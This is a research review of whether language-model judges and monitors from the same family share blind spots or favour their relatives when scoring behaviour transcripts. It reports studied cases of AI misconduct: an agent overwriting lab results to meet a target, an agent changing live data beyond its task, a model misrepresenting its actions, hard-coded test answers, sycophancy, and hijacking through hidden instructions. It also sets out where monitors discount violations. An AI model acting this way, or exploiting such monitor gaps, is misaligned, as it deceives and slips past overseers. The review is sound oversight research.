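Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide about as much information as $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx 2.18$ independent votes, though this doesn't mean that any two of them could replace the nine. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

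Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth about 2 on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose between a better and a worse answer. Asking the judges to reason first made matters slightly worse on the sentence task, raising the average correlation to 0.456.

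In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within families than across them, averaging 0.44 for the two same-family pairs and 0.39 for the others. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The configurations varied the prompt as well as the model, so some of the same-family pairs may be one model with two prompts.

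Newer models show no sign of making more independent errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when they answered questions rather than judged answers. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than across them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three Gemini models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 RewardBench pairs. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between two Gemini judges.

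| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, shopping data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, hard multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, recent models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The differences between families range from slightly negative to almost 0.2, so crossing families usually reduces correlation but leaves most of it in place.

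Hossain and colleagues also found that the recent models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight judges. The strong models may have blind spots in common that weaker ones avoid, but a few wrong reference labels could produce the same pattern. Two strong judges would usually both disagree with a wrong label, which would count as a shared error. If 3% of the labels were wrong and all judges otherwise erred independently, with true error rates of 5% for strong judges and 34% for weak ones, the measured correlation would be about 0.33 between two strong judges and about 0.07 between a strong and a weak one. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping some labels at random barely changed their results, but they report that check for the weaker judges, whose results wrong labels should affect least.

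Adding five of the small judges to the six recent models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote was then right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better, at 93.3%. Those three were the most accurate judges, and their errors were the most correlated of any panel tested.

Model family is an imperfect guide to whether models make independent mistakes, so a developer could measure differences between models directly. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by compressing pairs of responses to the same prompt. If two responses take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have a similar structure. The method adjusts for the responses' length and the characters they contain. Among 38 models, pairs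 with less similar responses gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after adjusting for meaning and ability. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Five-model panels chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. The method needs no labels, but it hasn't been shown to work for choosing annotators.

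### From fixed claims to transcripts

Most of these studies give two models the same questions or claims, but an annotator reads what another model wrote or did. If the model under study states the false claims it accepts, most false claims the annotator reads are ones that model has already accepted. The annotator also accepts a share $\text{FA}/p_1$ of these, where $p_1$ is the studied model's error rate.

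If the model and the annotator each accept 10% of all false claims, a related annotator with $\rho = 0.36$ would accept 42% of the model's false claims (a sensitivity of 58%), and an unrelated one with $\rho = 0.26$ would accept 33% (a sensitivity of 67%). The share of all false claims that both the model and the annotator accept differs by only about one percentage point between the two cases, but sensitivity differs by nine. Halving the related annotator's error rate to 5% would raise its sensitivity to about 71%, so accuracy still helps more than diversity in this example. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be even more correlated when one model judges another's output, but they didn't test this.

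Judging conduct also differs from judging factual claims, because two models can agree on every fact in a transcript and still disagree about whether the agent flattered the user or exceeded its instructions. The safety organisation Apollo Research has measured error correlations among monitors, which are closer to this task than correlations on trivia or maths.

An average correlation can hide a blind spot for one trait, just as an overall sensitivity can. For example, two related annotators might each miss 5% of cases for nine traits and 55% for a tenth. If each trait has equally many cases and the misses are independent within each trait, both annotators have an overall error rate of 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, no higher than the cross-family average for mass-mean probes. Yet 93% of the cases that both miss involve the tenth trait. Replacing one of them with an unrelated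 annotator that missed 5% of cases for every trait would cut the shared misses on the tenth trait from about 30% of cases to 3%. To find such a blind spot, a developer would have to compare the annotators' sensitivities one trait at a time.

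## Do annotators from different developers score behaviour transcripts differently?

Annotators from different developers do score behaviour transcripts differently, sometimes by a wide margin, but mainly because some are stricter than others with every model. Most studies that give the same transcripts to annotators from several developers find little or no extra leniency toward an annotator's own model family. For chat answers, by contrast, Awuni and colleagues found that annotators scored their own family 3 to 8 points higher.

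### Three judges on the same transcripts

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests this most directly. Its benchmark puts 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, strategic deception and self-preservation. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past fundraising success when the model objects. The judge reads the conversation alongside a list of desired and problematic behaviours for that scenario, then scores it from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

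Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge, and three of the 24 models were Claude models. To check for favouritism, Petrova and Burden had judges from three developers score about 450 of the same transcripts.

| Judge | Average score | Standard deviation | Claude models' lead over other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | 1.54 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | 1.60 | 0.35 |

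The GPT and Gemini judges gave Claude models a slightly larger lead than the first row shows, so the Claude models probably did behave better, at least by standards that all three judges share. Without those two judges' scores, the first row might suggest favouritism.

The judges also spread their scores differently, so Petrova and Burden rescaled each judge's scores by its own average and standard deviation. The Claude judge's lead is then about 0.245 standard deviations, and the other two judges' leads are about 0.253 and 0.219. The Claude judge's lead exceeds the average of the other two by 0.009 standard deviations, or about 0.01 points on the original scale, which matches the residual they report.

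This residual has no reported margin of error and is less precise than it looks. If every model contributed equally, about 56 of the transcripts came from Claude models. With that many transcripts, the judges' standard deviations and the correlation of 0.77 between the Claude and GPT judges imply that the margin on the difference between those two judges' leads would be roughly ±0.28 points. The result makes a large family preference unlikely but doesn't rule out one of a quarter of a point.

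Petrova and Burden also had five people rate each of 50 transcripts. The raters' average scores correlated with the Claude judge's scores at 0.84, and 84% were within one point of the judge's score. This agreement supports the judge's scores in general, but it doesn't test whether the judge favours its own family, because the comparison doesn't separate Claude's transcripts from the rest.

People and the judge agreed much less about which problematic behaviours had occurred, with an F1 score of only 0.11, compared with 0.69 for desired behaviours. (F1 combines the share of the judge's marks that people also made with the share of people's marks that the judge also made, and 1 is perfect.) Petrova and Burden suggest that ambiguous criteria or the annotation interface may be partly responsible for the low agreement. Still, the 0.84 gives developers little reassurance that the judge can tell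 whether a transcript contains a particular fault.

### Strict with everyone or lenient to relatives

In a paired comparison, a judge has to pick a winner, so it can't go easy on everyone. A judge that gives scores can. The average score $S_{jm}$ that judge $j$ gives model $m$ can be split into four parts:

$$S_{jm} = \mu + s_j + q_m + f_{jm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_j$ is judge $j$'s leniency toward all models, and $q_m$ is how well model $m$ behaves according to the whole panel. The remainder $f_{jm}$ is how much more favourably judge $j$ scores model $m$ than those three terms predict. Only a favourable remainder for models from the judge's own family is family preference. General leniency shifts every model's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

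Comparing a judge with other judges on its own family's transcripts removes $q_m$ but keeps $s_j$. To remove both, one subtracts the same comparison made on other families' transcripts:

$$\text{family leniency} = \text{gap on own family} - \text{gap on other families}.$$

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second step matters. Three judges scored 25 models' replies to people in crisis by the share of criteria each reply met, weighted by importance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first, and the most lenient judge was also a Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick. Removing that judge lowered Muse Spark's score by 6.9 points out of 100, but it lowered the scores of models unrelated to any judge by 7.6 points on average, so the Meta judge hadn't favoured Muse Spark. Without that comparison, the 6.9-point drop would have looked like evidence of favouritism. Rein and colleagues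 found no clear family preference in the other two judges either.

The adjustment can also reveal a preference. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models score 3,000 replies from simulated mental-health, companion and coaching conversations from 0 to 5. Each family had written a third of the replies. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman report this difference as a self-preference premium of 0.99 and describe the GPT and Claude judges as mildly self-critical. However, the Gemini judge was lenient overall, averaging 4.56 across all replies, and the Claude judge was strict, averaging 3.67. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

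| Judge | Gap on own family's replies | Gap on other families' replies | Family leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The Gemini judge scored its own family's replies higher than the other judges did, but more than half of that gap came from general leniency. The Claude judge scored other families' replies almost a point lower than the other judges did, but its own family's replies only a tenth of a point lower. Measured by the difference between those two gaps, its family preference was the largest of the three.

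Even that may not be favouritism, because a strict judge takes off points for flaws and so has less to take off from a good reply. All three judges gave Gemini's replies below-average scores, and much of the Claude judge's strictness was in its scores for those replies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that a judge's strictness can vary with the quality of the essay, so treating it as constant is only an approximation.

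### Agents under pressure to break rules

The closest study to labelling agent transcripts is *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* by Li, Fung and colleagues (2025). They gave 12 models tasks with a performance target that gave the agent an incentive to break a rule. In one run, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it overwrote the lab results of 25 others.

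Four of the 12 models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, also served as judges. They scored every run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation. Li and colleagues left out each judge's scores for its own runs. Including them would have changed 6 of 318 verdicts, all from violation to safe.

The direction of those changes is weaker evidence than it seems. With three outside judges, two scores of 3 are enough for a violation. With a fourth judge, the median is the average of the two middle scores, so a low fourth score can turn a violation into a safe result. In one of the six cases, the scores were 0, 0, 3 and 3, giving a median of 1.5, which counts as safe. Any fourth judge who gave a low score would have had the same effect, whether or not the run was its own. A high fourth score can rarely turn a safe run into a violation, because the two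 middle scores would have to average at least 3.

Comparing how each judge scores its own runs with how it scores other models' runs is more informative. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the differences are in percentage points.

| Judge | Own runs it flagged | Own runs the other judges flagged | Difference on own runs | Difference on other models' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
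| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 80 | 17 of 80 | −2.5 | +4.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 of 78 | 49 of 78 | −3.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 of 80 | 35 of 80 | −5.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

Gemini has the largest gap on its own runs, but it was slightly lenient with other models too. GPT-5.5 and Grok were stricter than their fellow judges with other models and more lenient with themselves. Subtracting the last column leaves a self-leniency of 6.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.4 for Grok, compared with 3.5 for Gemini. These estimates rest on net differences of two, three and four runs, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they are statistically significant. Claude's zero doesn't show whether it is lenient with itself, because the other judges found no violations in its runs.

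Other agent benchmarks also found small effects. *INFUSE* (2026) tests whether hidden instructions in the material an agent reads can hijack it. Across 2,996 runs, compared with a Claude judge and a Gemini judge, a GPT-4o-mini judge was about 2.4 points more lenient toward GPT agents than toward other agents. That difference is small compared with the judge's own inconsistency, since it repeated its earlier verdict only 90.2% of the time on a control sample.

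*AURA-Eval* (2026) substituted DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the judge that shared a developer with the model under test. The share of runs labelled safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and none of the four changes was statistically clear. However, the rest of the panel stayed the same, which could have masked some of the replaced judge's leniency. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% with the related judge, GPT-5.4, which was between its scores with a Claude judge (51.2%) and GLM-5 (55.2%).

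*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) is a clear exception. Four judges scored simulated complaint calls, and each gave its largest advantage to service agents from its own family. All four effects were statistically significant, though GPT-5's was the weakest. The results may differ because the judges rated how fairly the agent had treated the customer, which is closer to rating a chat answer than to spotting a broken rule.

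### Sycophancy and political even-handedness

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that reason about images give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same responses, including their own. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's sycophancy, the GPT judge was 4.3 points lenient toward its own reasoning, the Claude judge was 7.7 points harsh toward its own, and the Gemini judge was neutral. A pooled analysis put the odds of a sycophancy label at 1.02 times as high when judge and model matched, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. But pooling averages a lenient judge with a harsh one, so the pooled effect could be near zero even if both tendencies were real.

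Neither a judge's general strictness nor its model family explained the largest disagreements. The Gemini judge labelled 70.1% of GPT's responses as containing sycophantic reasoning, while the other two judges averaged 42.5%. For Mistral's responses, the figures were 83.2% and 56.2%. For Claude's responses, the Gemini judge's rate was lower than the other judges' average, at 31.1% compared with 46.0%, even though Claude and Gemini are from different families.

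This odd pattern also affects the estimates for the other judges, because the adjustment compares each judge with the whole panel. The Gemini judge's low figure for Claude makes the other two look harsh toward Claude. Comparing the GPT and Claude judges directly avoids this problem. On GPT's responses, the GPT judge reported 40.3% and the Claude judge 44.7%, a gap of 4.4 points. On Gemini's responses, where neither was scoring its own family, they reported 16.6% and 19.6% respectively, a gap of 3.0 points. The difference between the two gaps puts the GPT judge's extra leniency toward itself at only 1.4 points.

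Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models with pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had treated the two sides alike, and Anthropic had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 regrade a subsample. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

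The two Claude graders' overall even-handedness scores for the models correlated at more than 0.99, and Sonnet's and GPT-5's correlated at 0.86. Anthropic concluded that the results didn't depend strongly on the grader. But these correlations are a poor test for family preference because they depend mostly on Llama 4, which Sonnet scored at 66%, while it scored the other five models between 89% and 97%. If another grader had scored both Claude models three points lower than Sonnet did, GPT-5 five points higher, and the rest the same, its scores would still have correlated with Sonnet's at 0.97.

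The two developers' graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which neither developer made. Anthropic inspected the disagreements and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded neutral but didn't engage with the request, while Claude failed them. Some of the disagreement may also arise because Anthropic couldn't calibrate the graders' confidence thresholds perfectly, since it used token probabilities for Claude and written answers for GPT-5.

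For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each score 362 transcripts per tested model, giving 1,086 scores per trait for each model. The published results average the three judges' scores without comparing them, so they don't show whether judges favour models from their own family.

Averaging also reduces favouritism, but it still leaves models with no relative on the panel at a disadvantage. Suppose each of the three judges gave its relatives an advantage of 0.03 on Petri's scale from 0 to 1. Claude, GPT and Gemini models would each gain 0.01 from the average, and Grok would gain nothing. Anthropic's finding that Grok 4 had an elevated rate of deception doesn't rest on the scores alone, because Anthropic also read the transcripts and saw Grok repeatedly misrepresent its own actions.

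### How much the averages can hide

As with chat answers, a small average preference can hide a blind spot for one trait. If the 37 behaviours in Petrova and Burden's benchmark were equally represented, a judge that scored related models one point too high on one behaviour would raise their average by only 0.03 points. Scoring them 5 instead of a correct 1 on that behaviour would raise it by 0.11. Both increases are well inside the margin of roughly 0.28 points.

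The comparison also contains few faults for a related judge to miss. By the main judge's scores, the three Claude models passed about 87% of scenarios, so a sample of 56 Claude transcripts would include seven or eight that didn't pass. If the judge had overrated another four transcripts by two points each, the average would have risen by 0.14 points, which would also be hard to detect.

Rescaling scores removes general leniency to isolate family preference, but both still affect a monitor that raises an alert at a fixed score. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the Gemini judge scored 9.7% of crisis replies below the failure threshold, compared with 26.7% for the GPT judge and 30.8% for the Claude judge. For the safety of advice, the figures were 1.5%, 4.1% and 15.3%. A developer using such a lenient judge would miss many failures in every model, whether or not it belonged to the judge's family.

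Judges can agree on rankings and still give different scores. When Rein and colleagues rescored their 25 models with three different judges, the ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.996, but scores fell by an average of 4.5 points. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' strictness varied by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and the correlations that developers commonly use to choose a judge did not reveal this variation.

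Changing the judge reveals only the faults on which judges disagree. Keeman and Keeman compared their three judges with a psychologist on 173 replies. Where the judges and the psychologist disagreed most about empathy, the judges tended to give 4 or 5 to replies that the psychologist considered warm but hollow and scored 1 or 2. Under the rubric, such replies should have scored no more than 3. Keeman and Keeman suspect that all three developers train their models to produce the same kind of warmth. If so, a judge from another company would be little help.

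That evidence comes from one psychologist, who also helped design the rubric. All three judges agreed poorly with the psychologist on empathy, but Claude did better than the others. Its agreement coefficient was 0.35, while GPT's and Gemini's were close to zero. Claude was slightly stricter than the psychologist on average.

Annotators are less likely to miss the same thing when the label is narrow. Three members of Islam and colleagues' team labelled 200 responses for sycophantic reasoning without seeing the judges' verdicts, and their majority label matched the judges' final label 97% of the time. But the judges were given both the correct answer and the wrong answer the user was pushing, and annotators seldom have that information when they read ordinary transcripts.

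## Does an annotator overlook the particular traits it shares with the model?

An annotator may overlook the traits it shares with the model. Related judges make similar errors when they score misconduct, and models prompted or trained to hold a political view are worse at flagging text that fits it. But no published study seems to have measured whether a judge with a behaviour such as sycophancy misses more cases of that behaviour in AI transcripts than an otherwise identical judge without it.

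### Noticing a violation and discounting it

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is the largest comparison of judges on agent misconduct. It had 16 models score 2,904 transcripts of coding sessions. A language model had edited real sessions to insert one of five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions or broader security problems. Each judge read the whole transcript and used a rubric for the relevant kind of failure to score its severity from 1 to 10. The judges did not know what the editing model had inserted or where.

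The reference scores also came from models. Several models that knew about the inserted failure scored each transcript, then reviewed and corrected the scores. Apollo's researchers refined this process until the scores matched their own view in 99 of the 100 transcripts they checked. They warn, however, that a judge may do well just by agreeing with the models that produced the reference.

To see whether judges made similar errors, Apollo Research subtracted each judge's score from the reference score and correlated the differences. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. At 0.78, one judge's errors account for about 61% of the variation in the other's. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also ranked the transcripts more similarly to each other (a correlation of 0.93) than any judge did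 to the reference (0.90 at most).

These correlations don't prove that two judges misread the same transcripts. The correlation also rises if both judges compress the scale, though it doesn't change if one scores everything a point too low. Suppose two judges' scores rise by only 0.7 points for each point of true severity, and their remaining errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If true severity has a standard deviation of 2.5, each judge's scores correlate with it at 0.91, about as well as the best judge's did. Their errors correlate at 0.47, even though the judges share only the compression. Mistakes in the reference scores would also raise the correlation, though they should do so for Gemini models too.

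The judges' written explanations show that a judge can notice a problem and still give it a low severity score. In one transcript, the user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran the full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to undo. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 a 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. With a cut-off of 7, none of the three Claude judges would have flagged the transcript, although all of them had noticed the problem.

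Claude judges often discounted violations like this, especially when the work looked local or internal, or when the agent had only planned the action. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead tended to overlook violations in sessions that looked like authorised work. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations the least, but GPT-5.5 also gave a severity score of 7, where the reference was 2, to an agent that had committed a website token that is public by design. Claude Opus 4.8 was still the best single judge at ranking transcripts by severity, so its discounting matters most when a fixed score triggers an alert.

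This is good evidence that Claude judges treat some violations as normal, but not that they do so because Claude agents behave the same way. The study didn't compare judges' scores for their own family's sessions with their scores for other sessions, and the inserted failures weren't the original agents' behaviour. The discounting would fit with related models sharing standards, but the study can't test that explanation.

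A reply in the study by Keeman and Keeman shows why the comparison with outside judges is needed. A user had the means of self-harm at hand, and a Claude model replied warmly without escalating or offering resources. The Claude judge identified the safety failure in its reasoning but scored the reply leniently. The other judges were lenient too. All three gave the reply at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, while the psychologist gave it 0, and the Gemini judge also gave it full marks for handling the crisis. Without the outside judges' scores, the Claude judge's leniency would look like favoritism toward its own model family.

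The judges in that study disagreed in only 204 of 3,000 cases about whether a message involved a crisis. They disagreed far more about how well the model had responded, so more of the disagreement came from their standards than from what they noticed.

### Quirks planted in Claude models

Another way to test a judge is to plant a trait and see whether the judge finds it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten quirks, such as flattering users, defending inanimate objects or writing code that hard-codes the answers to its tests. For each quirk, they generated 50 transcripts with the instructed model and 50 with the unmodified one, and repeated this three times. A Claude judge that couldn't see the instructions scored the transcripts.

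The scores clearly separated the instructed model from the unmodified one for all of the ten quirks except self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the unmodified model promoted itself about as often as the model instructed to. The judge could detect self-promotion, but comparing the two models' scores didn't reveal it because both models had the trait.

The same problem would affect any trait shared by a whole model family. If a developer compares each new Claude model only with an earlier Claude model, a habit they share will show no difference, however well the judge detects it. The developer would need to look at the absolute rate or compare the model with one from another family.

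The judge did report faults in unmodified Claude models. Bloom's written summaries described significant flattery in one and a 42% rate of high susceptibility to hard-coding in another. A separate test measured self-preferential bias, here meaning that a model chose an option because it was supposedly the model's own work. Claude Opus 4.1 ran the evaluation and was also one of the four Claude models tested. Gupta and colleagues obtained the same ranking as an earlier Anthropic test, which had measured how much a model's choices changed when an option was tied to its identity. If Claude Opus 4.1 had been much worse at detecting its own bias than the other models', the ranking would probably have changed. But a blind spot that affected all four models equally would not show up in a ranking.

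The planted quirks are weaker evidence about shared traits. Only the model under study received the instructions, so there was no special reason to expect the judge to overlook the quirks. A strong quirk also makes the two models easy to tell apart. If a quirk appears in 80% of the instructed model's transcripts and 6% of the unmodified model's, a judge that misses half the cases would report 40% and 3%, and the difference would still be obvious.

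The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of various judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. They caution that these two models did well partly because they had refined the judge's prompts by looking at the two models' failures. Even without that advantage, the sample would be too small to find a blind spot for one trait, because it covered 12 behaviours with only about three transcripts each. Given the margin of error, the 0.86 could be anywhere from roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

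### Avoiding an unpleasant label

An annotator can also miss a trait because it tends to avoid giving anyone an unpleasant label. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open-weight models label tweets that people had already labelled. The table shows how often each model missed harmful tweets and how often it flagged harmless ones.

| Model | Hate speech missed | False alarms for hate speech | Offensive language missed | False alarms for offensive language |
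|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr seldom labeled a tweet offensive, so it missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive ones. Mistral and Qwen applied the hate speech label to more than half of the tweets that contained none. Mistral labeled 75.2% of tweets as hate speech, when the true rate was 43.0%. Zephyr missed almost a third of the hate speech, but it wrongly labeled as many other tweets, so its overall rate was also 43.0%.

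Kotte suggests that post-training may shape these tendencies, but doesn't claim to have shown it, because the models differ in several ways at once. Zephyr was fine-tuned from a Mistral 7B base model, so it is related to the Mistral model in the table, yet the two err in opposite directions. This supports Kotte's suggestion and indicates that models built on a common base can have different blind spots.

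On another task, all three models mislabelled many clear opinions as neutral, so they underestimated how many tweets in a set opposed abortion. About 67.5% did, but Zephyr's labels gave 27.9% and the other two models' labels gave 43.9%. Switching between these annotators would have changed the size of the error without revealing it.

Changing the prompt didn't reliably help either. When the models were allowed to reason first, the share of hate speech that Zephyr missed fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, but the other two models missed slightly more. Telling the models to be safe and fair lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, which was further from the true figure.

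These are 7-billion-parameter models reading tweets written by people, so their error rates won't carry over to current annotators, but the difficulty they illustrate will. If a Claude judge misses deception by a Claude agent, it may share the agent's view of what counts as deception, or it may be reluctant to call anyone deceptive. Measuring its sensitivity only on Claude transcripts can't distinguish these explanations. Its record on other labels can't either, because a model's miss rate can differ widely between labels, as it did for Zephyr, which missed 32% of cases for one harmful label and 73% for another.

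### Giving the judge the trait

A more direct experiment would give the trait to one of two copies of a model and have both label the same transcripts. The closest published tests do this with political views as the trait and text written by people instead of transcripts.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) prompted models to adopt personas that had scored as strongly left-wing or right-wing on a political questionnaire. The models then labelled 688 Reddit posts, all containing hate speech against political groups, so the share that a model flagged is its sensitivity. The last column below is calculated from the others.

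| Model | Attacks on left-wingers: left persona flags | Attacks on left-wingers: right persona flags | Attacks on right-wingers: left persona flags | Attacks on right-wingers: right persona flags | Partisan effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 42.5% | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.4% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.2% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% | −32.6 |

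The partisan effect is the right-wing persona's sensitivity minus the left-wing persona's on attacks against left-wingers, minus the same difference on attacks against right-wingers. For the largest model, this is (41.4 − 61.2) − (75.9 − 63.1) = −32.6 points. The smallest model's left-wing personas flagged more of everything, so most of the gap between its personas cancels out in the subtraction. In the two larger models, each side was better than the other at noticing attacks on its own group.

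A test of overall accuracy would not have shown this. On a general hate-speech dataset, adding personas changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B only from 78.0% to 78.3%. However, a model given a persona is playing a part, so it may be predicting what such a person would say about a post that it would flag without the persona.

Training the view into the model avoids that objection. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) trained copies of RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text, on left-leaning or right-leaning news or social media, and then taught each copy to detect misinformation. The copy trained on left-leaning news averaged 87.0 out of 100 on material from five left-leaning outlets and 91.2 on material from five right-leaning ones. Copies trained on right-leaning text showed the opposite pattern. For example, both left-leaning copies accepted a misleading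 passage that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices, and both right-leaning copies rejected it. The verdicts were reversed for a passage that quoted Donald Trump on crime.

These results make it plausible that a judge is less sensitive to faults that fit its outlook. They are less informative about behaviour, because a model that flatters its users might still recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *Persona Matters* (2026), researchers steered three models toward various traits by altering their internal activations, then had them grade simulated students' answers. Graders steered toward "good" or "optimistic" marked more leniently, while those steered toward "evil" or "impolite" marked more harshly, so a bad trait doesn't necessarily make a judge forgiving. The effect was larger on English literature and language answers than on science answers, whose marking rules left less room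 for opinion.

There is also some evidence that models can recognise their own bad traits. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models' descriptions of themselves partly reflect this change, and shift again after training that realigns them. But describing oneself as harmful differs from spotting harm in a transcript. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) used a task closer to annotation, asking models fine-tuned on harmful advice to predict how harmful their own outputs are. Because each model is judging its own outputs, a lenient answer could come from self-preference as easily as from the shared trait.

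A judge's trait may also affect its scores in ways that its explanations don't show. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used prompts or fine-tuning to give judges a preference for a particular animal. The judges then scored lists of numbers or invented words, which couldn't name the animal, and models trained on those scores picked up the preference. The experiment tested training rather than flagging, so it doesn't show that the judges would have overlooked anything. But it does suggest that reading a judge's rationales isn't enough to rule out the influence of a shared trait.

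### A crossed comparison

The decisive test for a family blind spot would have two judges from different families label confirmed cases of the same trait in both families' transcripts. People would have to confirm the cases, and find them without relying on either judge's flags. If the cases came only from transcripts that judge A had flagged, judge A's sensitivity would be 100% by construction. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

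| Confirmed cases | Judge A flags | Judge B flags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from family A | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| 100 from family B | 75 | 78 | −3 |

Judge A catches 20 fewer of its own family's cases than judge B does. Part of that gap may exist because judge A is less sensitive to this trait in general, and the cases from family B suggest that this accounts for about 3 points. The estimated blind spot is therefore

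$$(60-80)-(75-78) = -17 \text{ points}.$$

The same double subtraction separated family leniency from general strictness in judges' scores. Researchers have to measure the difference in general sensitivity on the same trait, because a judge's leniency can change from test to test. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

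Some of the 17 points may come from judge B. If judge B also overlooks the trait in its own family, it will flag too few of family B's cases, and judge A's general sensitivity will look better than it is. The calculation adds the two judges' blind spots together. A third judge from an unrelated family can separate them. Suppose judge C flags 79 of family A's cases and 82 of family B's. Measured against judge C, judge A's blind spot is (60 − 79) − (75 − 82) = −12 points and judge B's is (78 − 82) − (80 − 79) = −5 points.

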